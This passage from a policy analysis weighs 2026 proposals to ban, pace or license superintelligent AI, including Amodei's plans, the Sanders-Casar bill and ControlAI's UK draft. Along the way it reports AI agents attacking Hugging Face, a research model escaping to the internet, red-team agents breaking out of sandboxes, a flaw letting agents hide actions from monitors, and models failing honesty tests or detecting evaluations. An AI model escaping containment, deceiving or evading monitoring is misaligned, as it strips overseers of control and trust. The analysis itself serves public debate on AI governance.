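Some signatories of the Statement find Ball's practical objections persuasive. The host of Cognitive Revolution signed it because he opposes a rush to superintelligence, but he dislikes the idea of regulating AI the way drugs are regulated. He thinks campaigners' reliance on the drug analogy supports Ball's claim that the Statement will be hard to turn into a workable policy. Ball had made a similar point when the Statement came out, writing that any practical version of it "would not feel nice to sign" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*).

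### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

Ball would rather regulate what people do with AI. Health inspectors check a restaurant's kitchen, but they don't regulate its computers, even though computers helped deliver the food. To reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, he would require companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders for pathogens. Screening would work whichever model designed the pathogen, and even if a person designed it without AI.

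Many governments also lean against a ban. According to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles in September 2026, which advise against new regulators for AI and favour existing rules for each industry.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest argument for this approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. A laboratory can invent a method quickly, but other people still have to turn it into products, learn to trust them and reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades for AI too, which would give society time to adapt.

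They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very intelligent system may do little harm if people don't give it access to money, machinery or other computers. They would control AI with familiar engineering methods, such as monitoring it, limiting it to the access it needs and building in ways to cut it off. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can scan for fraud and a bank can delay a suspicious payment.

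Some opponents of a ban argue that non-proliferation, which would let only a few companies build powerful AI, would make society less resilient. Thousands of other businesses would depend on those companies' models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, and independent researchers would have fewer chances to find it. People would also have less reason to strengthen their defences, so they would be badly prepared if someone stole a model or built one secretly.

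This is a strong objection to the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous models in a few hands. It is weaker against a ban that covers everyone, because then nobody would depend on a handful of approved superintelligences. A government could also ban superintelligence and strengthen its defences at the same time. It might even need the ban to have enough time to strengthen them, although people could lose interest in better defences once they thought the ban had solved the problem.

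Later events support some of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. They thought it would become harder to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and MIRI's drafters, who want a ban, agree that more efficient algorithms would gradually make a fixed cap on computing power ineffective. They also argued that companies have commercial reasons not to sell AI they can't control, and OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra fits that argument.

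Other assumptions look weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI systems would have to prove themselves on minor tasks before anyone trusted them with important ones, so people would discover bad behaviour while the stakes were low. But nobody had trusted the agents that attacked Hugging Face with access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI had neglected ordinary security. Still, their approach relies on companies doing that security work well, and OpenAI, one of the leading companies, hadn't.

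If Mythos did break into the National Security Agency's systems, as claimed, that strengthens the case for better defences, but it is also a bad sign for a policy that depends on defences keeping up.

It is too early to judge the prediction that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, but that prediction matters less for the danger that most worries advocates of a ban. Hospitals and factories may adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can start using its own system for research as soon as it works. If that research produced a much more capable successor, slow adoption elsewhere would not protect people from it.

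Ball accepts part of this objection. He told Shapira that lawsuits can't deal properly with the worst disasters, because no AI company could pay $100 trillion in damages for a pandemic. He still wants most rules to follow experience, as they did with cars. Tegmark thinks this approach worked for fire and cars because people could survive their mistakes and learn from them. He thinks it stops working once a technology is so powerful that one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs, which governments don't let people buy.

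### Scepticism about AGI

Some critics see no need to choose among these policies yet, because they doubt that AGI is close or that the term means anything definite. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they can learn too little about the physical world from text. Toby Walsh doubts that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI helps companies attract money and avoid scrutiny.

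Ball thinks superintelligence is possible but finds the concept "nebulous". He borrows a comparison from Amodei, who says "Chicago" is a good enough destination when you set out, but you need a street address as you get closer. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system will be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning and will have solved many of the great problems in mathematics. He wouldn't consider the system dangerous for those reasons alone, but he fears that a ban on superintelligence would prohibit it.

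Ball also doubts that AI that improves AI will run out of control. People have used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and neither process got out of control. Tegmark replied that people were part of both processes and slowed them down. Ball's examples are a good reason not to assume that AI would run out of control, but they are weak evidence about what would happen if machines did all the research.

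In another essay, Ball complains that many people in AI safety assume a superintelligence could "do anything". *What if superintelligence is just weak* replies that, to win a conflict with people, it would only have to be better than them at whatever decided the outcome. This is right, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a system.

If the sceptics are right, a ban on finished superintelligence would have no effect, so it wouldn't harm any business. But a cap on computing power would apply whether or not superintelligence was possible. If LeCun is right about language models, MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations would stop companies from training many useful models that could never become dangerous. Sceptics therefore have good reason to oppose the cap, but much less reason to oppose a narrow ban on the finished system.

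A ban is harder to justify if AGI is a confused idea than if it is only distant. Courts may never have to apply a ban if nothing fits its definition of AGI, but if that definition is muddled, prosecutors and judges may apply the ban to ordinary products.

Some sceptics support restrictions. Marcus doubts that language models will lead to AGI, but he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Torres doubts that AGI will destroy humanity but still wants the companies to stop unless they can show their systems are safe. Sceptics can also be wrong about timing. Tegmark says most professors he knew in about 2019 thought AI was decades away from mastering language, and ChatGPT appeared three years later.

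## Slowing or licensing instead of banning

Many people who build frontier models agree that pursuing AGI is dangerous enough to restrict, but they don't want governments to ban it. They would rather slow the work or require developers to get a regulator's approval before continuing.

### What the developers asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The Next Web reported that the letter asked Washington for a way to slow AI down and had 1,134 signatures at launch. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence.

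The signatories asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said the world currently lacks these tools. The Decoder pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Someone who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could therefore still sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI, as a company, said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

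The developers went to a government because none of them thinks it can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the comparison is right, a promise to slow down is worth little without a penalty for breaking it.

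But at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he would also prefer slower progress, but that an agreement with rival countries would be hard to enforce. A company that would slow down if the others did is not in a prisoner's dilemma, so it mainly needs good evidence that the others are slowing, which is easier to arrange than a penalty. Outsiders can't tell whether the offers are sincere, though, because nobody has had to honour one.

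### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

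Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. According to *Шефът на "Антропик"* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the evaluators could publish their main findings without company edits. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because competition law may forbid some of these agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. These could range from a ban on plainly dangerous uses to a general pause, which Amodei thought unlikely soon because countries could not easily verify it.

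Placing evaluators inside each company is the most practical part of the plan. If Hassabis and Amodei are sincere about slowing down together, the evaluators could give each of them evidence that the other is slowing down too.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He says today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair answer to what anyone would do with the time. But researchers will probably learn even more from next year's models, so the argument could always justify building one more unless Amodei adds a separate rule for when to stop.

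In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but doesn't want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that slow everyone down. This is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace, but it doesn't show that the current pace is right.

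Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the essay, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Without government support, the companies could take only the first step and as much of the second as competition law allows.

### How a licence would work

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed principles for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants regulators to be able to block particular models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the proposal in enough detail to follow a model through it:

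1. The developer assesses the model's alignment, monitoring and security when training begins and again when its own staff start using the model.
2. A government agency or licensed private tester checks whether the model could help people make biological weapons, attack computers, escape control or threaten national security.
3. If the model's abilities pass a set threshold, the developer has to show a matching improvement in safety.
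4. If the developer can't, the regulator can block further training, internal use or release.
5. If the model is much more capable than earlier ones, the developer waits 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next, except for safety work. The agency can extend the wait.

A moratorium would stop every developer, even one with an excellent safety argument, until some general condition was met, such as scientific consensus. A licensing system would let that developer continue while a careless rival waited, which would give both a reason to invest in safety. But the regulator would have to judge each model separately, often with poor evidence.

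The default when the evidence is unclear therefore matters a great deal. A strict licence, like that for a new drug, makes the work illegal until the regulator approves it, while a power to block leaves it legal until the regulator objects. Amodei's scheme seems to combine the two, because the developer has to prove safety once a model passes a threshold, but the regulator has to find a problem with a model below it.

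Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power. Better algorithms would make a fixed cap obsolete but not a capability threshold, though nobody can apply a threshold until there is a model to test. Amodei proposes no specific thresholds and would leave a qualified agency to set them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposals in June. OpenAI had given much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure the models, set the thresholds or find qualified assessors.

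The waiting period is easier to evaluate. Suppose a company takes eight months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. With no waiting period, the company would finish its fifth model after 15.5 months, and however many it went on to build, it would finish them all before month 16. With a wait of three months between models, the time to finish model number $n$ is

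$$T_n = 16\left(1-\frac{1}{2^n}\right) + 3(n-1)\ \text{months}$$

The fifth model would then take 27.5 months and the tenth about 43. The company could complete at most four generations a year, however fast AI became at research. This would prevent a sudden runaway, though a company could weaken the rule by releasing many small improvements, none "much more capable" than the last. It could also keep working with its older models during the wait.

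American officials have already restricted models because of what they could do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. So a government can restrict models based on capability tests, although in these cases it did so after the companies had trained them.

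In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory testing for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. According to BestHub, the requirement would apply only if the developer also had AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion. A successor to GPT-6 Astra would need testing, while the retailer's chatbot and AlphaFold would not. The secret start-up would be exempt because it is small and poor, even if it had found a much more efficient way to build AGI. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit new models at a tenth of Anthropic's computing threshold.

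*Coordinated Pausing* describes a middle course between licensing and a moratorium. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails these tests, its developer pauses the relevant work and the other developers pause similar work. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The paper discusses four versions, from a voluntary one that relies on public pressure to one required by law. A shared pause would remove much of the advantage that rivals gain when one company stops alone.

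### What the companies did voluntarily

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is a weaker version of the condition Hassabis set, and it means the public has less reason to expect Anthropic to stop as the race gets closer.

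The companies nevertheless held back several times later that year.

| What stopped | Trigger | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks before mid-August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities | OpenAI strengthened its research systems and expanded monitoring |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | OpenAI tested its defences and fixed the flaws it found |
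| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled in late September | Poor results on honesty and on staying within permission | OpenAI kept the base model for later products |
| Initial training of Anthropic's next model, November to January | No particular incident, according to Amodei | Due to start in January, but Anthropic may delay it further |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause came with significant delays to research and an estimated 20% increase in the computing needed to run the models being monitored. Staff were now expected to halt suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks, and the company later said it had restarted the run on 28 August.

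These improvements did not prevent the escape in September. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found ways to break out of their restricted environments and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that no route was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported flaws they had found in a separate pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause produced useful work, but OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough, a decision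 that a licence would give to someone else.

OpenAI also kept selling new models. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). The cancellation was a commercial sacrifice, since GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at long tasks without human help. But 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that OpenAI will build later GPT-6 models on the same base. OpenAI withheld an unsafe product, as a licensing authority would want, but did little to slow the underlying research.

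Anthropic's delay is closer to what Amodei means by pacing because no accident forced it. The company put off initial training by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and planned to move more than 100 others. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says AI companies are letting in the promised evaluators but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

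All these pauses are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. He accepts that self-regulation isn't enough, since one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

### Whether slowing leaves the danger in place

Miotti thinks slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". If nobody can control a superintelligence, building one two years later only postpones the disaster. Casar responded similarly to Amodei's November proposal, saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

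Amodei answers that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they understand its inner workings and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. More time lets them improve at all of these.

Bostrom's assumption about safety research makes it possible to compare the two views. If the risk of catastrophe is $p_0$ today and research removes a fraction $c$ of what remains each year, then after $t$ years it is

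$$p_t = p_0(1-c)^t$$

Suppose the risk is 50%. A two-year delay reduces it to 12.5% if research halves it every year, but only to 40.5% if research removes a tenth of it every year. If research makes no difference, the risk stays at 50% and Miotti is right. Nobody has measured $c$ for superintelligence. Even 12.5% would be a very high risk of catastrophe, so a short delay is enough only if the risk is already fairly low or research reduces it very quickly.

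Amodei's proposal also depends on tests that reveal a dangerous model before it can escape or hide its abilities, and on a regulator willing to block a very profitable product. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or why it would notice if it couldn't.

Miotti's objection holds if the control problem will outlast any slowdown that governments would tolerate, or if some developer will build superintelligence without using the solution. A licence that covered every company could deal with careless developers at home, but not abroad. But his word "nothing" is too strong, because even if control is impossible, a slowdown would leave more time to pass the ban he wants, unless politicians treated it as a reason not to pass one.

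Licensing could in practice be close to a ban. A licence that required proof of control would, like the guarantees Aguirre wants, prevent development until some developer could provide that proof. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But the company has already withdrawn one promise to pause, so a law would have to require it to stop.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei would probably say no, because two of his three reasons against pausing, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, would apply even if the whole world agreed to stop. Only his fear that authoritarian states would build it first depends on who joins.

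## How the bills of 2026 define what they ban

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a licensing system similar to Amodei's with the permanent ban he rejects. In Britain, ControlAI has drafted a bill that would also ban superintelligence. Neither bill forbids AGI by name, so whether either would stop companies from pursuing AGI depends on how it defines superintelligence and how it treats the steps toward it.

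### From "match" to "exceed"

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. The table compares the one-page summary they published first with the press release for the finished bill, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | Summary, 3 September | Release, 23 September |
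| --- | --- | --- |
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" people | "exceeds" people |
| Range of ability | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Models that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing" the federal government |

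The first version describes AGI but calls it superintelligence. S. 2604, a Senate defence bill from July 2025, had defined AGI in almost the same words. According to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, that bill covered AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a third bill, by Senator Josh Hawley, that uses similar wording for superintelligence. But Hawley wanted the government to evaluate AI systems rather than ban them, and a loose definition does less harm if it mainly leads to testing.

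The change from "match" to "exceed" lets a company build AGI as long as its system only equals people, but this may make little difference in practice because AI's abilities are so uneven. A system would probably pass people in its strongest domains long before it matched them in its weakest, so by the time it matched them in all domains, it would exceed them in most. It could even meet the definition of superintelligence before it was AGI. For example, a system that beat people in six of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, but had no long-term memory, would exceed people in most domains and still fall well short of AGI by their measure.

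Dropping the word "undermine" also makes the definition more sensible, because a chatbot that spread false stories about an election might undermine a government without having any chance of overthrowing it. The phrase about easy modification would have stopped companies from avoiding the ban by selling a very capable model with some of its abilities switched off. If the final bill omits that phrase, a court would have to decide whether an ability still counts when a customer can switch it back on.

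### Better than whom, and at what

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. "Human performance" could mean that of the average adult or of the best expert in each field. Today's leading models already beat the average adult at many kinds of mental work. Beating the best expert in most fields would be close to what Aguirre calls full AGI.

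The words "or tasks" cause a further problem because there is no agreed list of tasks to count. Suppose a prosecutor tests a model on 90 tasks, and it beats people on 45 of the 50 that involve text and 5 of the 40 that involve memory or vision. That is 50 out of 90, or 56%, which is most of them. If the defence adds ten more memory tasks, all of which the model fails, the same model's score falls to 50%, which isn't most.

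A system that doesn't meet this part of the definition could still count as a superintelligence under the other part, if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That other part is nearly the same as the definition in MIRI's draft treaty, and Hernandez's objection to banning an outcome applies to it. The treaty avoids the problem by allowing the aim to be inferred from a breach of its numerical limits, but an American prosecutor could hardly ask a jury to make that inference.

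### Whether the definition is too vague

American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or officials can enforce it however they like. The Supreme Court did this in 2015 in *Johnson v. United States*. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with certain earlier convictions, including convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical example of each crime, estimate its risk and decide whether that risk was high enough, with little guidance. The Court held that the law was too vague even though some crimes clearly fell within it. But it had no objection to laws under which a jury judges how risky the defendant's real conduct was.

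On this reasoning, courts are more likely to find the part of the bill about destroying humanity too vague than the part about exceeding people. Jurors would have to imagine how a system might destroy humanity and then decide whether its abilities would be enough. To decide whether a system exceeds people, they could at least look at its results on real tests, even if the lawyers disagreed about which tests to use. Penalties would be easier to defend if they applied only to intentional or reckless violations, because courts tolerate vaguer wording in laws that punish only people who knew what they were doing or ignored an obvious risk.

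Congress could remove much of the doubt by naming the tests and the scores in the bill, or by telling the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to publish them. But developers would then know exactly where the line was, and some would design systems to stay just below it, as gun makers did with their weapons under the assault weapons ban.

### The pause and the precursors

The temporary part of the bill is much clearer. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations, and a developer can work out for itself whether a system meets that threshold. Stan reports that the pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by filling the department's posts slowly.

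After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A chartered company's system could still be illegal if it turned out to be a superintelligence, because the ban on those has no end date.

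The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the abilities to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sponsors' descriptions don't make clear what would happen to a model that had one of them. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted the bill's ban on such systems, whereas Stan, who cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The sponsors' first documents also conflicted. The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban, but according to the summary issued with it, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

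The difference could decide whether today's models are legal. Even GPT-4.5 could pass as human, so it can deceive people when asked to. If the ability to deceive were enough for a ban, hardly any good language model would be legal.

Reason objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' release says that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. The objection is good if the bill bans precursors outright, but much weaker if officials would only watch for them or have developers remove them. The objection also doesn't show that any existing model meets the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors could answer that they want to stop these abilities because they already exist, but Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he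 is excited about medical breakthroughs. A broad ban on precursors would make that promise hard to keep.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors say is similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, a court action that would force the company to dissolve and permanently give up its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The penalties would also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans, so a team could be guilty before its system worked, as advocates of early action want. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the team was aiming at something the bill defines as superintelligence.

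### The British draft

The May 2026 draft of ControlAI's bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system to people. ControlAI wrote the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has presented the bill to Parliament.

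This avoids the arguments about which humans and which tasks to use, but the definition no longer has much to do with intelligence. A program that could only hack would count if it could seriously damage national security by getting past the intelligence services. A system fully under human control could also meet the definition, because the draft doesn't require it to act by itself.

Some existing models may qualify as superintelligence. The head of the US National Security Agency reportedly said that Anthropic's Mythos broke into the agency's classified systems. If it did, and could do the same to a British intelligence agency, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case that it is a superintelligence. Anthropic could reply that stealing an agency's files is different from stopping the agency from doing its job. ControlAI might be happy with either result, but Reason's complaint about the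 American bill also applies to a definition of superintelligence that covers a model already in use.

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for being vague, as American courts can with a federal law. They can declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal law to be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or the government changes it.

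Sobel had used a stricter definition in an earlier proposal. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which more than ten MPs from several parties supported, would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives its definition of superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three. It would be hard to prove to a jury that a system could upend international stability, but a minister with a last-resort power needs only to make a quick judgement, so vague wording is more tolerable there. A mistaken shutdown could still cut off hospitals and banks that used the same data centre.

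### How ControlAI would ban the steps before superintelligence

Most of ControlAI's bill deals with precursors to superintelligence, and these clauses would affect developers much sooner than the definition of superintelligence would. The bill divides the precursors into three groups, each with its own rules.

Precursor resources are inputs that officials can measure. The bill requires ministers to count computing power as one of them but sets no cap on it. Large suppliers would instead have to record who used their computing power, how much and, as far as they knew, for what purpose. Any supplier who suspected that a customer was breaking the law would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

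Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money on a large enough scale to buy infrastructure or hire people
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", with no meaningful human direction. Ministers would set the precautions developers must take to avoid improving these skills, such as removing certain material from training data and not rewarding the skills during training.

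The only precursor accelerant the bill names is automated AI research. Intentionally working on AI that does AI research with "material autonomy" would be a crime whether or not it led to superintelligence. Because the bill defines an accelerant as a technological or scientific objective, this is the closest either bill comes to banning a pursuit in itself. The ban also applies to what Hendrycks and colleagues call recursive AI, the most likely route from AGI to superintelligence.

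A developer may be able to avoid this offence, though. An AI system has material autonomy only if no person specified or approved its goals, designs and methods before each important stage of the research. A company could have an engineer approve each stage, and after a few hundred approvals the engineer might stop reading the proposals. Under the bill's rules on skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count, but the bill doesn't repeat those words for automated research.

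### Intent, recklessness and the engineer's defence

ControlAI's bill makes it a crime to intentionally do work designed to develop superintelligence or to help someone else develop it. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill automatically counts as helping. It is no defence that the work was meant to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or was a side project of other research.

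Read literally, these rules would criminalise some people whom ControlAI presumably wants to encourage. A security firm might train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, and report the weak points. The same agent could break into a network without permission, so the firm would have deliberately improved a precursor skill. Its managers could face life imprisonment for helping to develop superintelligence, even if the agent could do nothing else. An exemption for authorised security work would solve this, but developers of much more dangerous agents would then try to qualify for it.

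A developer who never intended to build superintelligence could be guilty of recklessness. The prosecution would have to show that the work created a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, and that the developer failed to consider this risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a precursor skill. This would cover accidental development of AGI, which a claims test misses. If a company improved its office assistant one release at a time and found that each version was also better at hacking, it could no longer defend itself by showing that all its documents described an office assistant.

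In deciding whether a developer was reckless, the court would consider any extra precautions the developer had taken that were meant to prevent superintelligence, but not precautions for managing a superintelligence after someone had built it. Amodei hopes that more time and better methods will let people build such systems safely. Under this rule, even excellent work on controlling a superintelligence would not help excuse building one.

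Individual employees would share the liability. An engineer who took part in the illegal work could escape conviction by showing three things:

1. He had no intention of doing anything that might contribute to an offence.
2. He could not reasonably have known that he was doing so.
3. He took all reasonable steps to make sure that he wasn't.

A junior programmer on a large project would probably find the third of these hardest. He may be unable to find out what the company will do with his code, and a court would have to decide how many questions a reasonable programmer would ask.

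The maximum sentence for an individual is life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the limit would be £1 billion, plus up to £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, its training data and the relevant hardware, except anything needed as evidence.

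The bill does more than a claims test would to encourage developers and employees to disclose problems. Ministers would have to protect employees who exposed crimes and create a self-reporting scheme, so that developers who had taken the required precautions would not be afraid to report an accident. Inspectors could test a company's models without letting it watch the tests or keep the results. This would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass, although the model might still detect that it was being tested.

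ControlAI also binds the government to its own ban, without the exemption for national security that worries Bostrom.

### Stopping construction instead

In March 2026, six months before he proposed to ban superintelligence, Sanders introduced a bill that needs no definition of AGI or superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. A site would count as an AI data centre if it was used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and either delivered at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or used liquid cooling.

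The second test is very clear, because an inspector can read a power meter and see a cooling pipe. It would also cover some buildings that have nothing to do with AGI, such as one housing a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. "At scale" is vaguer, because the bill doesn't specify the scale.

The bill quotes executives who have called AI dangerous, including Musk, Amodei and Altman, but only to explain why Congress should act. It would apply equally to a company whose executives had never mentioned AGI.

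But the moratorium would leave existing data centres running. One that draws just 20 megawatts could power roughly 15,000 H100 chips, which could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about eight days at the rate used earlier for MIRI's limits. Companies could therefore keep training frontier models in the data centres they already have. A shortage of space would eventually slow them down, but the moratorium would not ban any kind of AI.

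The conditions for lifting the moratorium also have little to do with whether AI is safe. Congress would first have to pass laws under which the government approves AI products before their release. Those laws would also have to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share its profits with the public, keep data centres from raising electricity bills and give local communities a veto over them. A breakthrough in controlling AI would satisfy at most the first of these conditions. Still, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting them, because one Congress can't bind the next. LegiScan's *US HB9442* records that members of the House introduced a matching bill in June. Both bills went to committee.

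### The bills applied to the four cases

GPT-6 Astra would probably have been a superintelligence under the summary of 3 September, because it can match people across a broad range of tasks. Under the bill's later wording, whether it is one depends on whom a court compares it with and which tasks the court counts. OpenAI's president has said he believes the company has reached AGI, and a prosecutor would certainly quote him. Whatever the court decided, the pause would stop OpenAI from training a successor with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Under ControlAI's bill, Astra's hacking ability would matter far more than its general intelligence. But ability alone would not make OpenAI guilty in Britain, because the bill exempts work done wholly abroad. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would find that exemption much harder to use, even if it trained its models in American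 data centres.

The retailer's chatbot could breach the bills only if it ran on a superintelligence. Both bills forbid deploying a superintelligence as well as developing one, so a shop that rented such a model to handle refunds might technically be breaking the ban. A retailer that didn't know the model was a superintelligence would have a good defence, because ControlAI's bill punishes only intentional deployment, and English courts generally presume that a serious crime requires knowledge of the facts that make it one. If the government published a list of banned models, the retailer could no longer say that it didn't know.

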